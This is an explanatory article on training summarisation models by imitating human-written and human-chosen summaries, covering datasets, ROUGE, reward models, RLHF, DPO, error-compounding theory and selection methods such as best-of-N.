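# Training summarisers by imitation of human-written and human-chosen outputs, and what this does for preference alignment

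## Summarisation, human feedback and imitation: what a reader needs to know first

Text summarisation condenses a document into a shorter text that keeps what matters. A language model, a program that predicts text piece by piece, can learn to do this by imitation. Engineers collect documents with summaries that people wrote, and adjust the model until it assigns those summaries a high probability. The model can also learn from human judgements. People choose the better of two summaries of the same document, and training shifts the model towards summaries that would win such choices. Both methods aim for preference alignment, which means that the model produces the outputs that people judge better on reflection and with the source at hand. Imitation serves that aim only to the extent that the imitated texts are good and the model learns the right things from them.

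Summarisation became an early test case because a good summary is hard to specify but fairly easy to judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a study from OpenAI, includes a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old man asking for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach with someone he met at a festival. His own summary mentions the beach, a three-year relationship and that he is "terrified". The summary from a model trained by imitation mentions the girl and the beach, and the one from a model trained on people's choices adds the cycling and the nerves. Any of these would do for most readers, and no answer key could list every acceptable version. But anyone can check each summary against the post, and might notice that the man wrote "terrified" in his summary but only "a bit scared" in the post itself.

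The researchers doubted that anyone could measure summary quality without human judges, which made summarisation a fair test of learning from people. The task was also low-risk, because a made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm. Their longer-term worry was about more capable systems whose errors would be subtler and more dangerous.

### The two datasets

Reddit users who write a long post often add a summary of a sentence or two, labelled TL;DR for "too long; didn't read". The TL;DR dataset contains about 3 million such posts with their summaries. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, comments, posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and posts from forums that a general reader could not follow, which left 287,790 posts. They then kept only the 123,169 posts whose summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens, and held back about 5% of these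 for validation.

The length limits matter because a longer summary can cover more, so a model might look better just by writing more. Summaries under 16 tokens were also usually poor. The remaining posts are a fairly narrow sample of human writing. About two thirds are about relationships, and many posters want advice from strangers.

CNN/DM, the other standard dataset, pairs CNN and Daily Mail news articles with the bullet-point highlights published alongside them. The human-written text that comes with a dataset (a highlight or TL;DR) is called its reference summary, and it serves as both a training target and a standard for judging other summaries. The CNN/DM highlights are an odd standard, because Stiennon and colleagues' labellers (the people they paid to judge summaries) gave them an average of 5.54 on a seven-point scale, but gave 6.23 to a baseline that just copies the first three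 sentences of the article. Part of the gap comes from length, since the copied sentences run about 50% longer, but correcting for length did not quite close it.

From a sample of 143 comparisons, the researchers then looked closely at the 20 in which the copied opening won by three points or more. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, often because the writer assumed the reader had already seen the headline. In 10, the highlights included information missing from the article. A model that imitated these highlights perfectly would reproduce both faults.

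### Why word overlap is a poor judge

The usual automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, which counts how many words and short word sequences from the reference summary appear in the generated one. ROUGE takes very little compute. But as the beach example shows, a good summary scores badly if it uses different words or includes different but defensible details, and CNN/DM has only one reference summary per article.

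In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DM articles, with five crowd workers rating each summary. Earlier research had found that ROUGE ranks summarisation systems reliably when its scores are averaged over many documents. For individual summaries, however, its rank correlation with the human ratings was only 0.26 to 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The team counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked among the top two of its article's five summaries. About 40% of the summaries that ROUGE classed as good met this standard. ROUGE is therefore poorly suited to be a training signal, because training acts on individual summaries.

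ROUGE also becomes less reliable as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with their labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from imitation-trained models, but on only about 50% of pairs from a model trained with human feedback, which is no better than chance.

The more recent *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic metrics with human ratings on seven datasets, including OpenAI's ratings of TL;DR summaries. It also reports generally weak or negative correlations for ROUGE and for BLEU, a similar score from machine translation. One variant of ROUGE reached a moderate correlation of 0.55 on a set of news summaries, while BLEU's correlation with accuracy ratings on scientific papers was −0.61. The paper focuses on evaluation without reference summaries, so these figures may not be directly comparable with those of Böhm and colleagues.

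### Policies, rewards and the main training methods

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, has a word for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation: a policy. A language model fits that description. The situation is the document *x* plus whatever part of the summary already exists, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole summary *y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

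$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_k \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that has already learned general language from a large body of text and trains it further to raise the probability of given target texts. For a target summary *y\** the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

Imitation learning is the broader term for learning to act by copying examples of good behaviour. For a summariser, it means supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on target summaries. The formula doesn't depend on where a target came from, so a person may have written, picked or corrected it.

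Preference data are records of which of two or more outputs a person judged better. Comparisons are easier to give consistently than marks: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to make fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. From such records one can train a reward model, which reads a document and a summary and returns a single score *r*(*x*, *y*) for how much people would like the summary. If a labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

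$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that the labeller prefers the first summary, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the reference summaries.

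Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to score well on the reward model. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and pays a penalty for moving away from it:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

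The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output. It also keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are more meaningful. This form of RLHF therefore uses the model trained by imitation both as the policy's starting point and as the reference that the penalty keeps it close to.

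Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a later method that drops the separate reward model. It rests on a fact that Ziegler and colleagues had already used: the policy that maximises the penalised reward has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model one must stay close to. Solving for *r* expresses the reward through the policy itself, up to a constant that cancels when one compares two summaries of the same document. Putting that expression into the reward model's loss gives

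$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

which trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected summaries.

Researchers usually report results for these methods as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's summary to a stated alternative. The alternative may be the reference summary, another model's summary or the output of a crude baseline, and a win rate means little unless the reader knows which.

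### Four things a person can supply

Comparisons are only one form of feedback. Stiennon and colleagues suggested that labellers could also write summaries, edit a model's summaries, or explain why they preferred one summary to another. Someone helping a model summarise the beach post could do any of the following, and each can produce a text for the model to imitate.

- Write a summary from scratch. Such a demonstration is already a target, and SFT can use it as it stands.
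- Choose between summaries that already exist. Training can then imitate the chosen one and discard the rest. The person contributes selection only, so the target can be no better than the best candidate on offer. A reward model can also do the choosing in the person's place, over far more candidates than anyone would read. Sampling N summaries and keeping the one with the highest score goes by the name best-of-N.
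- Edit a draft, say by adding that the pair will cycle to the beach. The corrected text becomes the target. The draft and its correction also form a preference pair, since the editor presumably thinks the second better.
- Criticise a draft in words: "this leaves out that it is his first date." A comment is not a summary, so there is nothing yet to imitate. A model has to rewrite the draft in the light of the comment, and training imitates the rewritten version, or refinement, an approach known as imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).

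The four kinds of feedback differ in how much work they take and how much information they give the model. Choosing between two summaries requires only reading, but it yields at most one bit of information and doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected summary. An edit or a comment does show what was wrong. A demonstration gives a complete answer but takes the most work, and Stiennon and colleagues never collected a set of high-quality demonstrations to match their comparisons because it would have been too expensive.

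### How far people agree

All four kinds of input depend on human judgement, and people often disagree about summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Even so, two labellers comparing the same pair of summaries agreed only 72% of the time in the training data and 73% in the main evaluations, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers agreed with one another at about the same rate, 73%, plus or minus four points.

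If there is a majority view on every pair and labellers depart from it independently, 73% agreement means that a single labeller sides with the majority at most about 84% of the time. Taking the most common answer of three labellers helped a little, raising agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

Labellers disagree partly through carelessness and partly because they differ over what a summary is for. In one case, a woman wrote about her anxiety before shopping for a wedding dress. One summary wrongly described her as unsure whether to try dresses on, but it also covered her trouble with the bridal party. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that reflection settles many cases, though people may also converge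 simply because they discussed the question.

Edits seem to carry a somewhat clearer signal. When labellers made small changes to improve a summary, separate judges preferred the edited version 84% of the time.

### Early experiments, and where models stand now

Two groups trained summarisers on human judgements in 2019. Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward to their 2,500 rated summaries and used it to train two existing systems. Readers preferred the results to those of ROUGE-trained systems, though the tests covered only 20 to 30 articles each. Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on 60,000 judgements in which labellers picked the best of four summaries. They called the resulting models "smart copiers" because they lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. The models beat the reference summaries 96% of the time on TL;DR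 and 84% on CNN/DM, but beat the first three sentences of the source only 45% and 40% of the time.

The team concluded that the labellers had rewarded something other than the quality the researchers had in mind, because copying is a safe way to be accurate and checking for copying is a quick way to judge accuracy. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices, against 25% for guessing, but with their labellers on only 46% for TL;DR. Labellers were supervised closely in the 2020 study in response to this failure, and they again preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries to the Reddit authors' own.

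Whether current models summarise better than people depends a good deal on which people they are compared with. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) compared human references with summaries from five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on Chinese fiction, science news, multi-article news, academic talks and EU law. Crowd judges ranked the human summaries higher, with win rates between 0.66 and 0.90. The human summaries led on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude led on coherence.

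Several earlier studies had found that readers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to tests that asked for a single overall preference, in which fluent prose can hide thin content. That cannot fully explain the difference, because their own win rates also come from overall rankings. The human-written references also differed, and a hurried line under a Reddit post is easier to beat than a professional's summary of a legal text. The models in the 2026 comparison were only prompted, and the authors note that models fine-tuned for summarisation might perform differently.

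## Imitating human-written summaries: the training objective and the quality of the targets

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target summary, whether it was written by a hurried Reddit author or a professional summariser of EU law. How well the resulting model summarises therefore depends on what the training objective rewards and on how good the targets are, and researchers have found problems with both.

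### The loss, one token at a time

The probability of a summary is a product over its tokens, so the loss for a target $y^*$ is a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_k \log \pi(y^*_k \mid x, y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_{k-1})$$

Each term is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the author's next token, given the document and the author's preceding tokens. For example, if a summary opens "First date tomorrow", each word is one token, and the model gives the words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, then the three terms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, for a total of about 4.61. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise all three probabilities a little. Because the probabilities at each step must add up to one, the total probability of the other possible next words falls.

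In their 2020 experiments, Stiennon and colleagues gave the model the forum's name, the title and text of the post, and the label "TL;DR:", and trained it to continue with the author's own summary. They trained on each post once, in batches of 128.

Different people summarise the same document differently. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that an author picked at random writes summary $y$ for document $x$. The average loss over many authors then splits into two parts:

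$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy of the authors}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)}$$

The entropy measures how much the writers vary among themselves, and training cannot change it. Training can reduce the second part, the KL divergence from the writers' distribution to the model's, which reaches zero only when the model gives every summary the same probability as the writers do. With ordinary references, $p$ is the distribution of summaries that people actually write. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) uses the same identity, but its $p$ is an ideal distribution in which a summary's probability grows exponentially with its quality.

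The order of the two distributions matters because the loss weights each summary by how often authors write it. If the model gives almost no probability to a summary that authors do write, the loss is large, and if it gives none, the loss is infinite. A bizarre summary that no author would write adds no term to the loss, so giving it probability raises the loss only by leaving less for the others. The model therefore has to spread its probability over everything its authors wrote, whether careful or careless.

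The TL;DR dataset has only one summary per post, so the model has to estimate this distribution for each post from similar ones. If a fifth of the people who post about first dates exaggerate their nerves, as the writer of the beach post did, the best-fitting model will exaggerate about as often.

### How a model comes to repeat an invented fact

Suppose ten people summarise the same post. Seven write faithful summaries, all in different words, so each of these has probability 0.1. The other three all write the same sentence, which contains an invented fact, so that sentence has probability 0.3. The model with the lowest possible loss gives the eight texts these same probabilities. If it writes by sampling, its summary contains the invented fact 30% of the time, the same rate as in the human summaries. If it always outputs the most likely summary, the invented fact appears every time, even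 though most of the human summaries are faithful.

A more truthful model would have a higher loss. The exact copy has an average loss of 1.97. A model that gives the invented sentence a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among the seven faithful summaries has an average loss of 2.75. Readers would presumably prefer this model, but further training on the same ten summaries would turn it into the exact copy.

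Searching through all possible summaries for the likeliest is impractical, so many systems simply take the likeliest token at each step, which is called temperature zero. This can produce a different summary from the likeliest one. If all seven faithful summaries open with "First date" and the invented one opens with "Terrified", the faithful opening has a combined probability of 0.7, so the model chooses it and ends up with a faithful summary. On TL;DR, Stiennon and colleagues found that very low temperatures gave better summaries than more random sampling, and they used zero in their final evaluations. Favouring likely outputs therefore seems to help overall, but it does harm when an error has a fixed wording while the truth can be phrased in many ways.

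### Where likelihood and quality come apart

Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons to expect a gap between making human-written text likely and writing good summaries. One is that the loss doesn't depend on how much an error matters. Suppose the next word in the author's summary of the beach post is "cycling". One model gives "cycling" a probability of 0.6 and "biking" 0.4, while another gives "cycling" 0.6 and "driving" 0.4. Both have a loss of 0.51 on this word, although the second would misinform the reader four times in ten. Over many posts, the second model would learn that "driving" seldom appears in summaries of posts about bicycles, but the loss penalises a false word no more than an equally rare synonym.

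The team also tested whether labellers preferred summaries to which an imitation-trained model gave higher probability. On pairs of summaries from models trained with human feedback, they did so at most 50% of the time, no better than chance, whereas the reward models matched their choices 62% of the time. These pairs were difficult to judge, and on the hardest of them even the researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time. Still, larger imitation-trained models did not reliably do better, so fitting human writing more closely does not seem to make a model's probabilities a better guide to what people prefer.

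Poor demonstrations also cause problems, because likelihood training has no way to mark a target as one to avoid. Labellers gave the top overall score of seven to 23% of the Reddit authors' summaries and to 20% of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them. The model came close to matching the Reddit authors, which was the aim of the training, but this meant that most of its summaries also fell short of the top score.

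### Drifting away from the author's text

Their remaining reason is that the model continues the author's words during training but its own words when it generates a summary. One odd token early on can produce an opening that no author would have written. Training prepares the model less well to continue such an opening, so the next token is more likely to be odd too.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, described this problem for imitation learning in general. A learner's actions influence the situations it meets later, so its errors compound, and their bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert grows with the square of the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each of *H* steps. It makes its first error at step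 *t* with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it is completely lost from then on, it loses that step and all the later ones, $H-t+1$ in total. The expected loss is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

If a summariser makes an error on one token in a thousand, and each error spoils that token and every later one, a 48-token summary has 1.2 spoiled tokens on average. A 480-token summary has about 99, which is about 85 times as many for ten times the length. If each error spoiled only its own token, the averages would be 0.048 and 0.48.

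The assumption that a learner cannot recover from one mistake is pessimistic for summaries, since a model that picks an awkward word can often still finish the sentence sensibly. But the 2020 paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can improve on the quadratic growth, even if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner can consult that expert during training.

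So the practical question is which further assumptions hold. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found a set under which ordinary imitation with the logarithmic loss avoids the quadratic growth. (Behaviour cloning is the usual name for supervised imitation.) Older analyses bound the error at each step and add up the consequences. Foster and his co-authors instead use the fact that the summed log loss is the log-probability of the whole text, so that minimising it amounts to estimating the distribution of whole texts. They measure the remaining error by the squared Hellinger distance,

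$$D_H^2(p, \pi) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{p(y)} - \sqrt{\pi(y)}\right)^2$$

which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no text in common. If training chooses from a finite set Π of candidate models that includes an exact match for the author, then after *n* examples

$$D_H^2(p, \hat\pi) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the text does not appear in this bound.

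If the author would always write the same text, the model's average score is then at most $4R\,D_H^2$ below the author's, where *R* is the highest total score a text can get. The proof counts any text that differs from the author's as wrong. Author and model agree up to the first departure, so the chance of a departure is the same whether the text so far comes from the author or the model. The proof therefore doesn't need to consider how the model continues after it has departed from the author's text. The whole guarantee is independent of length only if three conditions hold.

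- The set of candidate models includes one that matches the author.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step, as the transformers behind language models do. With a separate rule for each step, longer texts mean more to learn, which is how Foster and colleagues reconcile their result with the earlier impossibility proof.
- The highest total score does not rise with the length of the text.

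Summarisation meets the last condition if a judge gives each summary one overall mark. Human authors vary in what they write, though, which weakens the guarantee. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. The shortfall still doesn't grow with the length of the summary. If each token were scored separately, the number of examples needed could grow with the square of the length, and consulting the expert during training would not remove that growth in the worst case.

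The condition that a model can match the author is the hardest to check. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it fails. In the cases it constructs, the best available model has a squared distance of ε² from the author, but log-loss training returns a model with a squared distance of roughly ε²*H*, where *H* is the output length in tokens. If ε² is 0.0001, that is about 0.005 for a 48-token summary and 0.5 for a 5,000-token report, up to a constant factor.

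A model that matched its human writers almost perfectly but gave zero probability to one rare text they might produce would have an infinite loss, so training would favour a model that is worse overall. Rohatgi and colleagues show how to smooth the loss to prevent this, but their method needs the writer's own token probabilities, which people cannot supply. Even with smoothing, any method that minimises a sum of per-token losses keeps an error factor proportional to length in the worst case. An estimator from statistics avoids this factor in principle, but it requires solving a min-max problem that is impractical at scale. The team also proves, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can entirely remove the growth with length for a simplified class of language models.

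Experiments give mixed results. Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate expert programs that made a simulated figure walk and played an Atari game, and found that longer episodes did not widen the gap between imitator and expert. The imitator's failures did increase with length in a toy language task, where the model sees a string of opening and closing brackets and has to close the ones still open in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the task itself, since the expert network also had to become more complex as the strings grew. This is a different problem from drift, but longer summaries may well worsen both.

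For summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, drift is probably a smaller problem than the other two. Stiennon and colleagues expected feedback training to matter most for long outputs. These guarantees limit how much worse the model can be than the people it imitates, however good or bad those people are, but none of them makes it any better than those people.

### How good the references are

Labellers prefer the opening of a CNN/DM article to its reference highlights, even after a correction for length. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the copied sentences would score 5.68 if they were as short as the highlights, compared with 5.54 for the highlights. They pointed out that copying the opening of an article is therefore at least as good as imitating the references perfectly.

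A minority of bad highlights accounts for much of the poor average. Leaving out the 20 that lost by three points or more would have raised the highlights' relative score by about half a point. Highlights won by a similar margin in only 7 of the 143 comparisons. The researchers found material absent from the article in ten highlights, or 7% of the sample, but the true share could be much higher because they looked closely only at the 20 that lost badly.

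References in another common dataset, XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, have similar weaknesses. In *ALIGNSUM*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked three students to rate 25 of these references on a scale from one to five. The references averaged 4.2 for fluency but only 3.2 for consistency with the article and 3.16 for relevance. GPT-3, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 3.6 for consistency and 3.8 for relevance. The sample is small, but the pattern of fluent references with weaker content fits what the OpenAI team saw on CNN/DM.

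Reddit posters wrote the summaries in the TL;DR dataset without pay or instructions, and Scheurer and colleagues hired experienced annotators to write replacements. Each annotator compared two model-written summaries of a post, criticised a third, and then wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. Human judges preferred the annotators' summaries to the posters' own 72.0 ± 3.2% of the time. Some of the advantage may come from having just studied three attempts at the same post, but the result still shows that people can write much better summaries than the dataset's references. In a 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, crowd judges ranked carefully written human summaries above those of current models, which suggests that models could still learn from good human targets.

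### Filtering, rewriting and grading the targets

An easy way to improve the references is to drop those most likely to be bad. The length limits that Stiennon and colleagues imposed on TL;DR removed 57% of the posts that had survived their other filters. Their reward model scored the discarded summaries more than half a point lower on average than the ones they kept. A half-point gap means that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring summary about 62% of the time, so the filter removed weaker writing on the whole, but also many usable summaries. It also doesn't address invented facts, which even a 24-token summary can contain. When the same team tried to clean up their preference data by leaving out low-confidence judgements or the labellers who agreed least with the researchers, the reward model did not improve and sometimes got worse.

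Rewriting the references addresses the problem directly but takes a lot of labour. According to Han and colleagues, annotators often spend twenty minutes or more on one news summary. At twenty minutes each, replacing the references for the roughly 286,000 CNN/DM articles in their training set would take about 95,000 hours. Han and colleagues therefore used existing rewrites, 200 for each of CNN/DM and XSum, with half of each set for training and half for testing. The annotators who wrote them followed a protocol that asked for fluent, coherent and faithful summaries, each covering what happened, when, who was involved and what came of it.

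To make 100 good targets go further, AlignSum combines them with much larger amounts of cheaper data, in three steps.

1. It builds three grades of target. For about four fifths of the articles, the target is the single sentence that shares most words with the rest of the article. For the remaining fifth, an open language model, LLaMA-2-7B, writes a summary to a specified length. The 100 human rewrites form the top grade.
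2. It removes cheap targets whose length is more than two standard deviations from the average human rewrite. On CNN/DM this keeps targets of roughly 30 to 98 tokens.
3. It trains the model on the two cheap grades first, going through them three times, and then on the human rewrites alone, going through them twenty times.

The team applied this to BART-Large, a model from 2019 that is far smaller than GPT-3, starting from versions already trained on the original references. ROUGE-1, the share of overlapping single words, measures how close each system's output comes to the held-out rewrites:

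| System | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| BART-Large trained on the original references | 46.01 | 28.73 |
| The same model after training on 100 rewrites | 46.57 | 40.19 |
| The same model after the full AlignSum procedure | 48.83 | 42.38 |
| GPT-3 with a plain prompt | 42.98 | 38.50 |
| GPT-3 prompted to reason through the annotators' protocol | 49.73 | 44.36 |

On XSum, most of the gain comes from the 100 rewrites alone. On this measure, these examples of what the annotators wanted helped more than years of work on models that imitate the original references. On CNN/DM, the rewrites alone hardly helped, and most of the smaller gain came from adding the cheap data.

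The order of training mattered a great deal. Mixing all three grades together lowered the score on CNN/DM to 37.63, below the 41.38 of a baseline with none of AlignSum's components, while training in two stages on the same data raised it to 48.39. The likelihood objective explains this because it counts every target equally. The rewrites make up about one target in 2,600 in the mixture, so the best-fitting model mostly reproduces the other two grades. Training on the rewrites last gives them far more weight than their number would. Adding more summaries by LLaMA-2 brought no clear improvement.

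AlignSum's advantage over GPT-3 is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3 scored higher on both datasets. AlignSum's scores also depend on how the 200 rewrites are split into training and test halves. Over five random splits, they ranged from 47.8 to 51.8 on CNN/DM and from 40.4 to 45.7 on XSum. The test rewrites follow the same protocol as the training ones, so word overlap partly measures whether a system has learned that protocol's style.

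Three students also compared AlignSum's output with GPT-3's, using the step-by-step prompt, and judged it equal or better in 72% of cases on CNN/DM and 65% on XSum. But they were told to fail any summary much longer or shorter than the rewrite, and otherwise to count how many of the rewrite's key elements each summary contained. In the ratings of 25 XSum articles, which did not compare summaries with a reference, GPT-3 with the step-by-step prompt scored higher than AlignSum on all four qualities, including consistency (4.4 against 3.72). AlignSum did beat the original references on all four. Han and colleagues reply that they aimed to match one particular set of preferences, which is fair, but it makes the result narrower than a general improvement in summarisation.

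A hundred good targets probably would not change a larger model in the same way. When the team trained LLaMA-2-7B on the same rewrites, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, its score on CNN/DM fell from 44.78 to 44.37. They suggest that models of this kind need tens of thousands of good examples.

### When an imitator can surpass its authors

If a model reproduces the distribution of the human-written summaries exactly and samples from it, its summaries are on average no better or worse than the human ones. More generally, for any quality score between 0 and 1, the average score of the model's summaries differs from that of the human ones by at most $D_H$, the Hellinger distance between the two distributions. Rohatgi and colleagues use this bound to guarantee that the model will not be much worse than the human writers, but it also limits how much better the model can be.

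Choosing likely outputs is one way to do so. In the reverse of the earlier example, the seven faithful authors write the same sentence and the other three each invent a different fact. The faithful sentence then has probability 0.7 and each invention has probability 0.1. Sampling still produces an invented fact 30% of the time, but the most likely summary is always faithful. Choosing the most likely text therefore helps when authors make different errors but word the truth the same way. It can increase errors when authors share an error or word the truth in many ways. Grouping the candidates by meaning before choosing would help with varied wording, because the seven faithful summaries in the original example have a combined probability of 0.7, against 0.3 for the invented one. Grouping would not correct an error that most authors make.

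A model trained to imitate human-written summaries can score higher than those summaries, but does not always. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries of CNN/DM articles. Summaries from T5, which Google had trained on the CNN/DM highlights, scored 5.92, while the highlights themselves scored 5.54 at almost the same length. The researchers' own 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same highlights, scored 5.40.

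T5 copied extensively from the articles, which may account for its success. A fact that appears nowhere in the article is hard to predict from it, so the model gives each particular invention little probability and gives sentences from the article more. T5's summaries were produced with beam search, which keeps several promising drafts and looks for a likely complete summary, so they would tend to leave the inventions out. By the same reasoning, T5 should still reproduce the other main fault of the highlights. Their writers often left out what the headline had already said, and a model learns to reproduce an omission that many writers share.

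On TL;DR, models trained to imitate the Reddit reference summaries did slightly worse than the references, even at temperature zero. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with about 13 billion parameters to the references 43% of the time. Presumably the model's own mistakes cancelled out whatever it gained by avoiding individual writers' slips.

Averaging also removes strengths that few summaries have. If only one author in ten mentions that the couple will cycle to the beach, the most likely summary leaves it out, just as it would leave out a detail that one author made up. A model that favours the most common content can therefore write better summaries than the average author in its training data, but it has no way to identify the best author.

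## Imitating summaries that people chose

Training on ordinary references does not single out the best summaries, but someone can choose the targets before the model imitates them. One round of this process has three steps.

1. The model writes several summaries of each document, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A labeller compares them with the document and picks the best one, or a reward model picks the one with the highest score.
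3. SFT raises the probability of the picked summaries, and the rest go unused.

Labellers choose from candidate summaries, so nobody has to write one. If the candidates come from the model itself, the training texts resemble what it will write later, which should reduce drift. But if every candidate leaves out an important detail, the chosen summary will too.

### How much one choice improves the targets

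Suppose half of a model's summaries are good, and a labeller sees two independent samples for each post. Both are good in a quarter of the pairs and both are bad in another quarter, so the labeller's judgement matters only in the remaining half. If the labeller picks the good summary in 73% of these mixed pairs, the share of good summaries among the chosen ones is

$$0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.73 = 0.615$$

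A perfect labeller would bring it to 75%, since a bad summary would then be chosen only when both candidates were bad. More generally, if a share *p* of the model's summaries is good and the labeller is right about a share *a* of mixed pairs, one round changes *p* to

$$p' = p + p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

If the model learns to reproduce the chosen set exactly, the share of good summaries rises from 61.5% to about 72% in the second round and to about 82% in the third. The gain is largest when half the summaries are good. A model with only 10% good summaries gains about four points in a round, because most pairs contain no good summary to pick.

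The 73% figure is how often Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other. An individual labeller may be correct up to about 84% of the time, and at that rate the first round would reach 67%.

Labellers would barely notice the first round's improvement. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, derive the exact win rate over the starting model for a model that perfectly imitates the chosen half of such pairs. Let *q*(*y*) be the average probability that a labeller prefers summary *y* to another summary of the same document from the starting model. Then, averaged over documents,

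$$\text{win rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}_y\big[q(y)\big]$$

In the example, *q* is 0.615 for a good summary and 0.385 for a bad one, so the variance is 0.0132 and the win rate is 52.6%. Reliably distinguishing that win rate from 50% would take about 1,400 comparisons. Even a model that wrote only good summaries would win 61.5% of the time, because the judges are as error-prone as the labellers.

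The variance term also shows that choosing cannot help if the model's summaries are all about equally good. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend more varied candidates and show that stricter filters can raise the win rate further. For instance, suppose two labellers judge each pair independently and training keeps only the summaries that both pick. If they choose at random between summaries of equal quality, about 71% of the kept summaries are good, nearly the same share as after two ordinary rounds. This method requires a second judgement on every pair and discards about 45% of the pairs.

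### Top marks, preferred halves and repeated rounds

OpenAI trained several of its GPT-3-era models with a method it called FeedME, which applied SFT to human-written demonstrations and to model outputs that labellers had rated seven out of seven for overall quality. A fixed standard like this can reject every candidate, whereas choosing the better of two summaries always yields a training target, even if both are bad. When good outputs are rare, labellers also have to rate many outputs for each one kept. A similar filter would have discarded four out of five summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter imitation-trained model.

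A cheaper option is to reuse comparisons already collected for a reward model and apply SFT to the preferred summary in each pair. This needs no new labels, but the summaries come from whichever models were in use when the labellers compared them. If both candidates in each pair came from one model with distribution *p*, the ideal imitator of the preferred summaries has probabilities proportional to *p*(*y*)*q*(*y*), where *q*(*y*) is the probability that labellers prefer *y* to another summary drawn from *p*. If *q* is twice as high for one summary as for another, imitation therefore only doubles the ratio of their probabilities.

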